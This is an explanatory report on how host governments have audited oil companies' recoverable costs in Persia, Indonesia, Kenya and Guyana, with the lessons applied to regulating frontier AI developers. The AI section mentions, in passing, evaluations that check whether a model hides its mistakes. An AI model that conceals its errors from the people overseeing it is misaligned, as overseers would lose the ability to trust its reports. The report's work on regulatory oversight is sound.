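# What host governments learned from auditing foreign oil and mining companies, and what it implies for the oversight of frontier AI developers

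## What is hidden from the state in a mine, an oil field and an AI laboratory?

A host government is the government of a country where a foreign company extracts oil, gas or minerals. In most countries the state owns the deposit. The company provides the money, equipment and engineers, and the two sides divide what comes out of the ground. What the state receives depends on the company's records of the quantity produced, its quality, its sale price and the cost of extracting it. Host governments have been trying to check those figures for about a century by hiring accountants, writing audit rights into contracts, posting inspectors at mines and buying shares in the projects.

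Governments now face a similar difficulty with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what an official would want to know about how these companies train and test their models is in the companies' own records. Whether governments' long experience with oil and mining can help them oversee AI developers is an open question.

### Three ways to pay a state

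A royalty is a charge on output. The company hands over, say, 10 per cent of the oil or of its value as soon as production starts, whether or not the project makes money. To check a royalty on volume, officials need little more than a reliable count of the barrels. To check a royalty on value, they also need the price, which depends on quality. Light crude oil usually sells for more than heavy crude, and the value of a tonne of copper ore depends on how much metal it contains, which is measured by a laboratory test called an assay. Costs usually don't enter the calculation, but some royalty rules allow the company to deduct transport to the point of sale, according to the United Nations' *Production Sharing Contracts* (2020), a draft chapter for a tax handbook.

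A profit tax takes a percentage of what remains after costs, so officials need all four facts. On sales of $1,000m and costs of $600m, a 30 per cent tax yields $120m. If the company reports costs of $700m instead, the tax falls to $90m, and inspectors at the wellhead or the export terminal would see no difference.

The third method, production sharing, is common for oil in Africa and Asia and rare in mining. Under a production-sharing contract, the company pays for exploration and bears the loss if it finds nothing. If it finds oil, it first takes part of the output to recover its spending (the "cost oil") and then splits the rest (the "profit oil") with the state. Most contracts cap the cost oil in each period, so the state receives something from the first year of production. Many also add a royalty, and most add an income tax, so officials may have to check the same costs for a single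 field under two sets of rules.

### What a disallowed dollar is worth

How much a state earns from an oil field depends heavily on the costs the company claims, as a hypothetical example shows. In one year, a field sells $1,000m of oil, and the company claims $600m of recoverable costs, which is spending the contract lets it take back from production. The contract caps cost recovery at 75 per cent of sales, or $750m, so the company can recover the full claim. The remaining $400m is profit oil, which the state and the company split equally. The state therefore gets $200m and the company gets $800m, of which $600m repays its costs.

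Now suppose that an audit ends with $100m of the claim struck out for good, a disallowed cost. The company recovers $500m, the profit oil rises to $500m, and the state gets $250m. The $100m did not all go to the state. It moved from the pile that belongs to the company alone into the pile that the two sides share, and the state owns half of that pile. Each disallowed dollar is therefore worth 50 cents to the state. Leaving royalty and income tax aside, the general rule is:

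state's receipts = state's share × (sales − recovered costs)

where recovered costs are the claimed costs or the cap, whichever is lower. The United Nations chapter gives a range of 40 to 85 per cent for the state's share under fixed splits, so a disallowed dollar can be worth anything from 40 to 85 cents.

The same arithmetic affects the company's incentives. If the company spends a dollar on the field, it gets the dollar back in oil but loses 50 cents of profit share, so the state in effect pays half the bill. Even an honest operator therefore has less reason to economise than if it were spending only its own money. If the company claims a dollar it never spent, or one it paid to an affiliate (a company under the same ownership) for a service worth much less, its owners gain up to 50 cents.

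The cap can delay the state's gain from an audit. Suppose the company claims $900m in the same year. It can recover only $750m, the state gets half of the remaining $250m, or $125m, and the unrecovered $150m goes into the cost bank, the running total of costs that the company may recover in later years. If auditors then disallow $100m, the cost bank shrinks to $50m, but the state's receipts this year do not change. The state receives its half of the disallowed $100m later, provided the field produces enough that the company would otherwise have recovered those costs. An official who looked only at this year's revenue would conclude that the audit had achieved nothing.

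### Why the company knows more

Several firms usually share an oil field, and one of them, the operator, runs it and keeps the accounts. The operator estimates each month's cash needs, pays the suppliers, and holds the invoices and receipts in its own office. It also drafts the annual work programme and budget that officials later review. A government that wants to know whether a drilling rig stood idle for ten days in March starts with the operator's records.

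Some of the evidence auditors need is held abroad. Operators commonly use technology and services from foreign affiliates, and the United Nations chapter describes an industry practice of charging for these at cost. To confirm that a charge includes no mark-up, an auditor would have to see what the affiliate itself paid, which is recorded in the affiliate's own books. Oxfam's *Examining the Crude Details*, a study of cost audits in Ghana, Kenya and Peru, warns that companies may deduct ineligible or exaggerated costs, often paid to related parties, and treats the right to audit as a government's essential tool against this.

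The knowledge a government needs for an audit tends to be split between agencies. The energy or mining ministry often administers the contracts, while the tax authority, which has staff who can read accounts, may find the contracts unfamiliar and hard to apply.

### Where audit rights came from

Early oil concessions could promise the state a share of profit and give it almost no way to work out what the profit was. In May 1901 the government of Persia, now Iran, granted the British financier William Knox D'Arcy a sixty-year right to search for oil in most of the country. *The D'Arcy Concession* (Norouzi, 2025) reproduces the terms, which entitled Persia to 16 per cent of the annual net profits of any company formed to work the concession. No article defined net profits or mentioned access to the accounts. Persia could appoint a commissioner to arrange supervision, but only "by agreement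 with the Concessionnaire", the party to be supervised.

The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a forerunner of BP, took over the concession in 1909. Five years later the British government bought a controlling stake, which gave it more access to the company's accounts than Persia had. The minister Reginald McKenna told the House of Commons in July 1916 that the Treasury could appoint people to investigate the company's "accounts and affairs" (Hansard 1916). Persia had to ask the company for access. When the company proposed, around 1919, to replace the share of profit with a flat payment per ton, an official suggested that an accountant compare the two. He wrote that the accountant would need the company's books and that the company "must be invited to agree to this" (Qatar Digital Library, *File 2249/1915 Pt 3*).

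By then the two sides were already in dispute. Armed bands had cut the company's pipeline in February 1915. The company held Persia responsible, put the damage at £614,000 and withheld royalties. Persia hired a British accountant, William McLintock, to examine the accounts of the company and its subsidiaries. The fullest account of his findings is a Persian memorandum to the League of Nations from January 1933, held in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 82/34 II (F 94) APOC Concession*. McLintock put the real loss from the pipeline damage at about £20,000. He also found that the company had deducted too much for amortisation (the yearly write-down of its assets) and considerable sums for interest, and had subtracted income tax before calculating Persia's 16 per cent.

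Persia wrote this account to justify cancelling the concession, and Britain contested other parts of it before the League of Nations, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Anglo-Persian Oil*. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* supports the outline, including the finding that the company was at fault, but says a different man, the British Treasury official Sydney Armitage-Smith, started the inquiry. In late 1920 the company dropped its claim and offered £1m to settle what it owed up to March 1919, and Persia accepted. The Iranian government later claimed, in the Iranian Embassy's *Some Documents on the Nationalization of the Oil Industry in Iran*, that the company had never allowed an audit, which is hard to reconcile with Persia's own memorandum.

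Inspecting the books once settled one bill but left the meaning of "net profits" unsettled. The British government conceded that the phrase was "open to various interpretations" in a memorandum of December 1932, held in the Qatar Digital Library's *F 80 File 82/34 I APOC Concession*. In December 1920 Armitage-Smith negotiated an agreement that set out how to calculate the royalty but confined it to profits from Persian oil. In an opinion of July 1921, in the same Qatar Digital Library collection, Persia's London lawyers suspected that he had given way because the company threatened to dispose of its subsidiaries. The Persian prime minister never put the agreement to parliament. For some years, according to the company's chairman, accountants for the two sides resolved most of their differences. Then the payment fell from £1,288,000 for 1930 to £307,000 for 1931, and in November 1932 Persia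 cancelled the concession. Encyclopaedia Iranica relates that the shah and his advisers had come to believe the company was using cash dealings with its subsidiaries to cut Iran's share.

Indonesia wrote state checks into the contract itself, whereas Persia had needed an invitation to see the oil company's books. On 18 August 1966 Indonesia's national oil company signed the first production-sharing contract, with a small American firm. *The Indonesian PSC* (Roach and Dunstan, 2018) explains the new form as a response to the old concessions, which had left governments with little control over their own oil. The largest oil companies opposed it, fearing a precedent, but little-known American independents accepted it. The contractor could take up to 40 per cent of each year's production to cover its costs, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie (2018), and it had to submit its work programme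 and budget every year for the national company's approval. Its tax was calculated from audited profit oil, so the calculation required an audit. Under contracts of this type, the contractor receives no oil for spending that the state's representative has not approved.

The large companies were right about the precedent. *Exploration Development in Indonesia* (1970) reports that Indonesia had concluded 40 oil agreements by 1970, compared with 7 before 1966, and Roach and Dunstan name 25 other countries that have used the model. They also describe how gently the first regulator, the national oil company, used its powers. It had limited experience and worked closely with the contractors it was supposed to check. It could refuse a cost, but it did not yet know enough to judge whether the cost was reasonable.

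### Training, evaluation and internal deployment

A regulator might want to inspect three of an AI developer's activities. The first is training, which produces a model. Software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model performs well on very large quantities of text and other data. Further rounds of training shape how the model answers and acts. Developers measure the scale of training as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A regulator would want to know how much compute went into a model, what data the developer used, when training began, and what the later rounds changed.

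An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it hides its mistakes. Results depend heavily on the conditions. A model that fails a task in one attempt may succeed with software tools and a hundred attempts. A score is therefore of little use without the version of the model, the tools and time it had, and the test results the developer chose not to publish.

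Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, before or without releasing it. Staff may have it write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Customers never see this use, so they cannot report problems with it. A regulator would want to know which models the company uses internally, what tasks they do, which systems they can access, and what has gone wrong.

Whatever AI laws entitle officials to ask, the developer holds the answers, as an oil operator does, which is why the two are compared here. Some of the parallels are close. Compute is a quantity, like barrels of oil. An evaluation resembles an assay for which the mining company picks the sample and runs the laboratory. Internal deployment resembles a producer's burning of oil in its own operations. In 1951 the Iranian government complained that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had burned about 2 million tons this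 way the year before and paid no royalty on it, because the royalty applied only to oil sold in Iran or exported.

Published comparisons for AI draw mostly on finance, aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The comparison with oil and mining still needs testing and could fail in several ways. A host government owns the oil and can set terms before anyone drills, whereas no government owns the models. A tanker's cargo can be measured again at the port of arrival, but a training run has no equivalent second check. The largest difference is probably in whether losses can be measured and recovered. An oil auditor who misses $100m of false costs has lost the state $50m, which a later audit may still recover from future production. A regulator who misses a dangerous capability cannot put a figure on the loss, and may have no later production from which to recover it.

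## What does a contractual audit right let the state see, and how is it lost?

Modern production-sharing contracts usually include a clause that entitles the state to examine the company's accounts, which the D'Arcy concession lacked. The clause may be only a few sentences long, but it has to settle which officials may see which records, how soon they must act, who pays, and what happens when the two sides disagree. According to the United Nations chapter, one country may use different versions of its contract for different areas, so an official who knows the audit terms for one field may not know them for another.

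Kenya's contracts with the British company Tullow Oil are a useful example of how an audit clause works, because Kenya's state auditor has examined what officials did with it. The government signed contracts for two blocks in Turkana County in 2007 and 2008, and Tullow found commercially viable oil there in March 2012.

### Which records

The contract required Tullow to keep accounts that recorded its spending in "reasonable detail". Every quarter the company had to send the petroleum ministry a cost recovery statement showing the costs brought forward, the costs paid in that quarter and the new total. Every year it had to submit a report that compared actual spending with the budget, item by item, and explained the differences.

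Practice was different, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Preparedness of the State Department for Petroleum to Monitor Costs* (2021). Tullow sent its first cost recovery statements, which went back to the start of 2011, in September 2016. They did not break down the spending, and officials filed them without reviewing them or sending the company any comments.

To audit a total, officials needed the daily rates and invoices behind it, which the company held. Kenyan law still prescribed no format for reporting recoverable costs when the Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, gave evidence to lawmakers in 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Auditor-General Flags Gaps in Turkana Oil Plan, Urges Parliament to Tighten Oversight* summarises her evidence.

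The clause covered the contractor's "books and accounts", which do not obviously include the books of an affiliate that sells the contractor technical advice. To find out why oil companies' charges for technical services were so high, the Kenya Revenue Authority, the national tax agency, had to turn to a commercial database to compare them with what unrelated companies would charge. Oxfam found in 2018 that the agency had not yet resolved the question, but that the companies had started to describe their costs more carefully once they knew the agency had the data.

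### The two-year clock

The ministry had two calendar years after each period to audit the books, and it had to complete an audit within one year. If it did not audit the books within two years, or did not notify the company of a discrepancy within three, the books counted as correct under the contract.

The two-year limit on audits ran from the end of each accounting period, whether or not the state had received any figures for it. By the time Tullow's first statements arrived in September 2016, the limit had passed for 2011, 2012 and 2013, and officials had about three months left to audit 2014. They could have asked to inspect the books without waiting for the statements. In November 2013 the energy ministry had already begun looking for a consultant to audit the explorers, according to Business Daily's *Tullow's Sh150bn exploration bill raises queries on costing methods*. The Standard's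 *Kenya audits Tullow Oil's expenditure in Turkana County* reports that a later attempt to recruit an auditor was not the ministry's first.

The first audit began in 2018. By then, on Oxfam's reading, Kenya could audit only the costs from 2016 and 2017. It could no longer audit the $1.8bn that Tullow had spent between 2008 and 2016, although the company could still recover that money from future production. Nobody knows how much of that spending an auditor would have rejected, so Kenya's loss is unknown. If an auditor had rejected 5 per cent, or $90m, and the state's share of profit oil were half, as in the earlier hypothetical field, the missed deadline would have cost Kenya $45m.

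The ministry asked to review the older costs anyway, and Tullow agreed. Oxfam warned that the company might still try to reject any adjustment for the years before 2016. Tullow had agreed to show its records but not to accept a lower total, so officials could find that a cost was false and still have no power to remove it.

Descriptions of the consultants' work are hard to reconcile. The Office of the Auditor-General calls it in one place an audit of 2017 and 2018, and in another an exercise on costs from 2010 to 2018 "based on agreed upon procedures". In such an exercise, accountants report the results of a fixed list of checks but give no opinion on whether the accounts are right. The same review concludes that the department had not audited the company's books, and that the books for years before 2016 might count as correct. The Standard's *Tullow sinks Sh180b in Turkana oil* reports that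 a ministry audit put the early exploration spending at 180 billion shillings. That figure does not show how much of the spending the contract allowed Tullow to recover. In 2026 Gathungu told lawmakers that her office had still received no approved statement of recoverable costs for either block.

Governments probably delay audits partly because an early audit brings in no money, since there is no cost oil to reduce until a field produces oil. Oxfam observes that tax authorities in developing countries more commonly wait to audit costs until income tax starts to flow, and it praises the Kenya Revenue Authority for starting sooner. But the company spends heavily for years before the first barrel, so if the time limit for audits is short, the right to audit exploration costs can expire before there is any oil to share.

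Companies have a reasonable case for some deadline on audits. A firm that expects to recover $1.8bn wants to know that the figure is settled, especially if it hopes to borrow against the field or sell its stake. Evidence also gets harder to find as staff leave and suppliers close, and disputing a ten-year-old invoice may cost more than the invoice is worth. But these reasons don't explain why the audit period should start before the company has delivered its accounts. If it started on delivery, a company that reported promptly would get the same certainty, and one that reported five years late would gain nothing from the delay. The same reasoning seems to apply to an audit right over AI training records.

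Kenya has since moved towards longer periods, though the various limits do not fit together well.

| Kenyan rule | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Model contract, 2008 | Two years to audit costs; three to give notice of a discrepancy |
| Petroleum bill, 2017 | Eight years to audit costs |
| Petroleum Act, 2019 | Seven years to audit costs |
| Income Tax Act | Seven years to assess a petroleum company's tax |
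| Tax Procedures Act, 2015 | Companies must keep tax records for five years |

The ministry told Oxfam that the spirit of the 2017 bill was to protect existing companies from changes, so in principle the eight-year audit window applied only to new contracts. A longer window also helps little if companies no longer have their invoices. A tax official may assess a company in the seventh year, but the company has to keep its tax records for only five. Cost auditors would face the same gap unless the petroleum contract or another law made companies keep their cost records for longer.

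Kenya also planned to have an independent consultant carry out another audit, of Tullow's costs from 2021 to the end of 2024, according to Mwanaspoti's *State to audit Tullow Oil spending*. That audit could not be finished before 2025. If the old two-year limit still governed the contracts, it would by then have been too late to audit the costs from 2021 and 2022. Gathungu warned in 2026 that even under the seven-year rule, contractors' accounts could stand by default if audits were late.

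### Which agency may audit

The 2008 model contract gave the ministry the job of auditing costs, but the ministry was slow to begin. The Kenya Revenue Authority at first thought the task was partly its own, but came to accept that it was the ministry's. The national oil company asked to audit Tullow's project, and the ministry agreed but would not pay for it. The Auditor-General's office also wanted a direct role. Oxfam advised against that, arguing that the office knew little about petroleum and would duplicate the work of others.

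The ministry was not clearly the best equipped of them. The tax agency had a longer time limit and could demand records from taxpayers, inspect goods, and search and seize. But oil companies told Oxfam that the agency lacked the expertise to judge matters such as the going rate for a drilling consultant. A joint team might have combined the ministry's knowledge with the tax agency's. By July 2020 the petroleum department had drafted an agreement to bring tax staff into cost audits and was waiting for the tax agency's comments.

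Kazakhstan's government was pursuing claims of more than $160bn against the owners of the Kashagan oil and gas field, who include Eni, Shell, ExxonMobil and TotalEnergies, partly over deductions that it disputed. Matvienko's *Kashagan Dispute*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that arbitrators barred the tax authorities from auditing the companies' share of production profits because the existing agreements gave that task to the energy ministry. The wider arbitration continued. On this account, the state kept its right to audit but could not choose which agency carried it out. A government that comes to think its tax inspectors would do the work better may therefore need the companies' consent to send them.

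Companies that insist on a single named auditor are usually trying to avoid repeated audits, and the number of agencies interested in auditing in Kenya suggests that the worry is realistic. Each audit takes the company's accountants time, and two agencies may reach different conclusions about the same invoice. But if the named agency does nothing, no other agency has the right to step in. Gathungu told lawmakers that Uganda and Indonesia had dealt with this by giving their state auditors an explicit mandate to audit oil companies' recoverable costs, and she asked Parliament to strengthen Kenya's law.

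### Payment, secrecy and refusal

Under Kenya's 2008 contract, the minister could make up for the ministry's lack of staff by requiring the company to appoint an independent auditor of international standing every year, subject to the government's approval. The company would pay the auditor and add the fee to its recoverable costs. Under an even split of profit oil, the state would eventually bear half the fee, and only once the field was producing. The minister seems never to have used this power, since no audit of recoverable costs took place before 2018. An auditor whom the company appoints and pays may be less inclined to challenge it, but even a cautious annual audit would have produced a breakdown of costs while the invoices were recent.

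Instead, the ministry hired its own consultants in 2018 with a World Bank loan of about $500,000, on terms that required them to train officials as they worked. Companies sometimes object to audits because they bear part of the expense. But the consultants' fee was less than 0.03 per cent of the $1.8bn that Tullow had spent by 2016.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A company's files may contain geological data that would help a rival bid for the neighbouring block, or rates that a supplier offered on condition of secrecy. These are good reasons to forbid officials to publish or share the records, but weaker reasons to stop officials from reading them. In India, state auditors of production-sharing contracts waited more than a year for documents and met objections that the material was confidential. Such a delay would use up more than half of a two-year window like Kenya's.

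Governments can be secretive as well. By 2018 Kenya had signed at least 44 oil and gas contracts, but only 10 were public. Tullow supported disclosure, but the government refused it. Outsiders had no way to check Tullow's claim that its contracts protected it against changes in economic terms.

The Kenyan contract terms set out by the Office of the Auditor-General include no penalty for a late or missing cost statement. They penalise delay only by the state, which loses its chance to challenge the costs. Tax law is much harsher on companies. A company can face a penalty of between 20 and 75 per cent of the tax it underpaid for a false or misleading statement, and double the tax avoided for a tax avoidance scheme.

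Without such powers, an auditor has to request documents and wait for them. Gathungu's office asked for documents on a pilot scheme that trucked Turkana crude to the coast between 2017 and 2020, but did not receive them. A report on the scheme reached the office years after the trucking ended, only a week before she appeared in Parliament.

A company can contest an audit's findings. If it disagrees with the Kenya Revenue Authority, it can object to the agency's commissioner, then appeal to a tax tribunal and then to the courts. Disputes under a petroleum contract may go to arbitrators instead, as they did at Kashagan. Until there is a binding decision, the cost remains in dispute, and the state needs records good enough to defend the auditors' finding. The Office of the Auditor-General warned that Kenya's petroleum department would have no reference point in a dispute, because it had never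 obtained a breakdown of the accumulated costs.

### Approving the budget in advance

An auditor sees a cost after the company has paid it. Officials who must approve the annual work programme and budget can question a cost while the company can still avoid it, for example by hiring a cheaper rig or drilling one fewer well. Indonesia's early contracts strengthened this power by giving the company no oil for spending that the state had not approved.

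Kenya's version was weaker. The company had to submit its exploration programme and budget three months before the year began and present them in person. The minister then had 30 days to suggest changes. The company had to consider the suggestions in the light of "good international petroleum industry practice", but it did not have to accept any of them. It then had to send the minister the programme it had adopted. However, another clause in the contract defined exploration costs as those incurred under an approved programme and budget, which gave officials an argument for refusing costs they had never approved.

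Officials made little use of it. Tullow's plans were due each September but came the following February, because the company was waiting for its partners' boards to approve them. By the time officials saw the budget, the year was well under way and Tullow was already spending. The Office of the Auditor-General found both a presentation date and an approval date for four of the years it examined. The department approved the budget on the day Tullow presented it in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and took eight days in 2013. The files contained no sign that officials had ever suggested a change, and officials did not query the differences between what Tullow had budgeted and what it spent. Tullow submitted 43 per cent of the quarterly progress reports due between 2012 and 2019 for one block and 53 per cent for the other, and officials did not ask for the missing reports.

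A shortage of staff explains much of this. In July 2020 the department had 34 technical staff for 171 posts, and the review's breakdown by job adds up to only 16. The department had no petroleum auditors, economists or engineers, no written procedures for reviewing a budget, and no separate money for monitoring costs. Policy may also have played a part. Before the 2012 discovery, Kenya was trying to attract explorers with liberal terms, and a government doing that has little reason to dispute a drilling budget.

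Approving a budget unread may be worse than not approving it at all. If a company spends without approval, the state can still object, and the Office of the Auditor-General expected disputes over such spending. Once officials have approved a budget, the company can answer a later audit by saying that the state agreed to the cost in advance. Companies also have a fair complaint about slow approvals, since they pay for a rig by the day even while it waits for a signature, and they may later add that expense to their recoverable costs. The 30-day limit protects them against such delays, but it helps the state only if someone is available to read the budget in that time.

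Kenya is starting to pay for the costs it did not review. Kamau's *14 years of false starts* reports that commercial production has begun at the Amosing 1 field, and by early December 2026 President William Ruto had launched the first consignment of Turkana oil, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The contractor has asked to raise the cap on cost recovery to 85 per cent of production, from 55 per cent in one block and 65 per cent in the other. Royalty aside, a 55 per cent cap leaves at least $45m of every $100m of oil for the two sides to share, while an 85 per cent cap could leave as little as $15m. Mark Ekwam, a former Tullow board member, urged lawmakers to demand independent cost audits every quarter, according to another report by the Parliament of Kenya.

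## What did audits of oil companies' costs find, and what came of the findings?

Guyana, unlike Kenya, obtained a detailed audit of what an oil company had spent before production began. ExxonMobil operates the Stabroek block off Guyana's coast. Its partners during the audited years were the American company Hess and the Chinese state company CNOOC. Their 2016 production-sharing contract gives the state half of the profit oil. By the end of 2017 the companies had claimed $1,678m of costs, going back to 1999, and the government hired the consultancy IHS Markit to check those costs.

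Day, Hassanali and colleagues (2021), in *Guyana Petroleum Cost Recovery Audit*, concluded that the government had reasonable grounds to dispute $214.4m, or 12.8 per cent of the costs the company claimed. Nobody has made a binding decision on whether to disallow these costs. The auditors wrote that most of them "may be valid" but that the company had not supplied the evidence to show it. They did not find that the money was misused, although Kaieteur News' *US$214M audit dispute with Exxon now before ICC* (2026) describes it as misused oil money. If Guyana won on every dollar, it would gain its half share, about $107m.

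### Which costs the auditors disputed

The auditors began with ExxonMobil's general ledger, a list of more than 37,000 transactions, and checked its totals against the cost statements sent to the government. They then compared over 700 invoices with 66 supplier contracts, which covered $926m of the $1,067m the company had paid to outside suppliers. The work took longer than planned because the ledger came from two accounting systems with different formats, the company and the government agencies were slow to answer questions, and the pandemic kept the consultants out of Guyana from February 2020.

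| Item | Disputed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate and similar charges entered directly in the ledger | $59.7m | Papers did not show what the charge was for |
| Affiliate charges billed through TRIAD, ExxonMobil's internal system | $44.6m | Missing or inadequate papers; some excessive hours |
| Drilling materials | $40.4m | Ledger named no supplier |
| Costs of the partners, Hess and CNOOC | $29.8m | Mostly spent before they joined the project |
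| Contracts awarded without competition | $28.5m | No proof that the price was competitive |
| Supplier invoices | $6.2m | Outside the contract, above its price, or unexplained |
| Local office | $4.6m | Purpose unclear or unrelated to the block |
| Other corrections | $0.6m | Ledger errors and unsupported stock adjustments |

The items add up to $214.4m. The auditors also recommended removing a $0.5m charge for seismic surveying (mapping rock with sound waves) but left it out of their total.

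The first two rows account for almost half of the disputed money. For the charges entered directly in the ledger, ExxonMobil typically produced a receipt showing that one of its companies had billed another. The receipt did not show what work the charge paid for or why that work concerned Guyana. The auditors examined $78.4m of these charges and accepted less than a quarter. TRIAD contained another $60.6m of charges between affiliates. The auditors queried $34.5m of that and, after seeing the company's documents, accepted only $37,826.

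However, the auditors disputed only $4.3m of the largest affiliate charge, which was $301m for the time of ExxonMobil staff outside Guyana. The accounting firm PwC had certified each year that the hourly rates contained no profit, and timesheets showed who had worked when. The auditors objected only to hours above a monthly limit, which was 200 for ordinary staff. They chose that limit themselves because the contract set none, so the company can argue against even this objection.

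The materials were mostly steel pipe for lining wells. ExxonMobil charged them to the project when they left its shore base, and for $40.4m of them the ledger did not list the supplier. The auditors could not match these items with a purchase contract, so they could not confirm the price, but they had no sign that the pipe did not exist. Materials made up 16 per cent of well costs, within the 15 to 25 per cent that the auditors expected.

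Most of the partners' $29.8m had invoices, but the auditors objected to it for a different reason. Hess and CNOOC had spent $28.8m on seismic data before they joined the project in January 2015, and ExxonMobil added the money to the claim as a lump sum in 2017. The auditors argued that a company could not recover spending from before it was a party to the contract, and that ExxonMobil already had access to the data. ExxonMobil can reply that the 2016 contract listed $460m of earlier costs as recoverable, and that this sum included the partners' spending. A lawyer would have to settle that question, because it depends on the contract rather than on invoices.

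### Were the costs too high?

Drilling made up 54 per cent of the claimed costs. The auditors compared the $903m cost of the ten wells with two sets of computer estimates, one totalling $861m based on the daily rig rates ExxonMobil had paid and the other totalling $880m based on market rates. The company's spending was within 5 per cent of both estimates.

The totals make these estimates look more precise than they are. The first set uses the company's own rig rates, so it cannot show whether a rig was too expensive. The second includes a 20 per cent allowance for contingencies, which makes the actual cost more likely to look reasonable. Both use the number of days that ExxonMobil took to drill each well, so neither can show whether the drilling took too long. For a single well, the auditors treated a gap of up to 30 per cent between the estimate and the actual cost as within the method's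 accuracy.

The totals also include one very expensive well, Liza-1, which was drilled in 2015 and cost $216m, compared with an estimate of $133m at market rig rates. The other nine wells together cost $687m, about 8 per cent less than the market estimate.

ExxonMobil drilled Liza-1 with the Deepwater Champion, a drillship it already had on long-term hire in the Gulf of Mexico, because using it meant that work could start sooner. It paid $707,620 a day, among the highest rates ever recorded for an offshore rig. The auditors were prepared to accept $585,000, a rate that about three quarters of comparable ships fell below. They disputed the difference for 123 days:

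123 × ($707,620 − $585,000) = $15.1m

If the auditors had allowed only the average market rate of $494,139, they would have disputed $26.3m. The contract required competitive prices but did not define "competitive", so an expert could reasonably choose either figure, or accept the full rate because the ship was available. For the next nine wells, the company hired a drillship at a rate lower than at least three quarters of market rates.

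The auditors found one other clear case of a high price, in which ExxonMobil paid a helicopter firm, without a tender, $1.6m more than a rival's tendered rates would have cost. The drillship and the helicopters together account for $16.7m, or 1 per cent of everything the company claimed. The auditors filed both sums under inadequate documentation, which covers $179.8m of the disputed total. The other $163m or so under that heading makes up roughly three quarters of the dispute, and for nearly all of it the auditors lacked adequate documentation but had not shown that the company overpaid.

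Other checks also favoured the company. It had used competitive bidding for 64 per cent, by value, of the supplier contracts that the auditors reviewed. Its contracts for subsea equipment came to $321m, below the $359m that the auditors' model had predicted. Ship-tracking data confirmed that the two drillships had been in Guyanese waters when the company claimed to be drilling. ExxonMobil therefore probably did not pad its drilling and subsea costs on a large scale. The affiliate charges are harder to judge, because auditors cannot compare a charge with market prices when it has no description.

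### Why the proof was missing

The company had deleted its accounting data from before 2004 under its own record-retention rules, but the deleted entries covered only about $3.5m of the $1,678m. Most of the undocumented spending was recent. Affiliate charges from 2017 alone accounted for $35.6m of the disputed money.

Weak reporting during the project did more harm. Each year ExxonMobil sent the government a one-page budget. It prepared a more detailed one for its partners but did not give the auditors a copy when they asked. The company overspent its budgets in five separate years, by $330m in total, and did not explain the overruns, although the contract required it to. Officials were entitled to watch the annual count of materials at the shore base, but the company had never invited them. The contract required few approvals before the company spent money, so officials learned little until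 the costs were in the cost bank.

Day and colleagues proposed some inexpensive changes. The company and the government could agree hourly rates and a cap on hours at the start of each year. The company could name the supplier in every ledger entry, describe each affiliate's job, explain its overruns at the end of the year, and tell officials about large contracts before awarding them. A later auditor would then have far less to argue about, because the company would have explained its spending at the time.

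### Five years without a decision

Guyana's government has had the final report since March 2021. In 2023 its natural resources ministry cut the disputed figure to $11m and then to $3m, before the government went back to $214m. The cuts could have been justified, since the company could still produce documents for most of the disputed items. To judge them, an outsider would need a list showing which document settled which charge. But the government weakened its own case by naming three figures for the same dispute, whichever figure is right.

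In September 2024 Vice President Bharrat Jagdeo said that the time for discussion had run out and that the $214m should not be in the cost bank. The next step under the contract was to appoint a sole expert, a neutral specialist who gives an opinion on the dispute. If the two sides could not agree on a name within 30 days, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that also appoints experts and arbitrators, would choose one. They were still discussing candidates in June 2026. In October the natural resources minister, Vickram Bharrat, confirmed that the choice had gone to the ICC but could not say when it would decide.

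The ICC was still looking for an expert in late November, according to Kaieteur News' *Two years on, ICC yet to select expert* (2026). Alistair Routledge, who heads ExxonMobil in Guyana, said it was checking candidates for conflicts of interest. The oil companies in the project, which now include Chevron, hire technical experts all over the world, so most specialists have worked for at least one of them. This is a plausible reason for some delay, and it makes the people best able to judge drilling costs the hardest to appoint.

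Once appointed, the expert must try to give an opinion within 30 days and has at most 60. The contract is less strict about the earlier stages, which take longer. More than two years after Jagdeo's announcement, the 60-day period has not begun.

ExxonMobil disputes the findings and has submitted responses, which the expert will review. Its vice president in Guyana, John Colling, said in June that the company would work with the government for as long as it took, and that the expert had to be objective and experienced. Those conditions are fair, but the company loses little by waiting. Kaieteur News' *ExxonMobil walks away with almost three times Guyana's debt without being audited* (2026) reports that the company has already recovered almost three times Guyana's national debt for its investments in the block. The headline is wrong about the auditing, but the complaint is reasonable because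 the company got its money back before the state had established which costs were valid.

If the disputed $214m is part of what the companies have recovered, Guyana is in effect lending them up to $107m until the dispute ends. At 5 per cent interest, the loan is worth about $5m a year to them, unless the final settlement adds interest. Jamaica Gleaner's *IMF urges Guyana to resolve Exxon cost-oil disputes, strengthen oversight* (2026) reports that International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff urged the government at the end of July 2026 to settle the outstanding audits quickly, by arbitration where necessary. The referral to the ICC followed within about two months, but it is unclear whether the IMF's advice prompted it.

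### The second and third audits

Two more audits are also unfinished. A local team, VHE Consulting, examined $7.2bn that the companies spent from 2018 to 2020 and found that they had charged $65m incorrectly. That is 0.9 per cent of the total, compared with 12.8 per cent in the first audit. The government has not published the third audit, which covers a further $19.6bn.

The fall from 12.8 to 0.9 per cent could mean that ExxonMobil's claims improved. The company adopted a more capable accounting system in 2017 and opened a purchasing office in Guyana in 2018. Its spending also shifted from exploration towards building production facilities, and large construction contracts tend to leave better records than hours worked in a head office. But the second team may have asked for less proof. At the first team's rate, it would have disputed about $920m. The lower figure cannot show that the claims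 improved until someone compares the two teams' methods.

The first audit gets most of the public attention but covers only 6 per cent of the $28.5bn of spending that the three audits examined. If the third audit, which is unpublished, had found problems in just 2 per cent of the spending it covered, it would have put more money in dispute than the first two combined.

### Findings in Congo and Indonesia

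In thirteen audits of oil costs in the Republic of Congo for 2004 and 2005, auditors judged about 15 per cent of the audited costs to be ineligible, meaning the contract did not allow them at any price, or excessive, meaning the company paid too much. Guyana's first result, 12.8 per cent, is close to this but measures something different, because it consists mostly of costs that the auditors could not put in either category without knowing what they were for.

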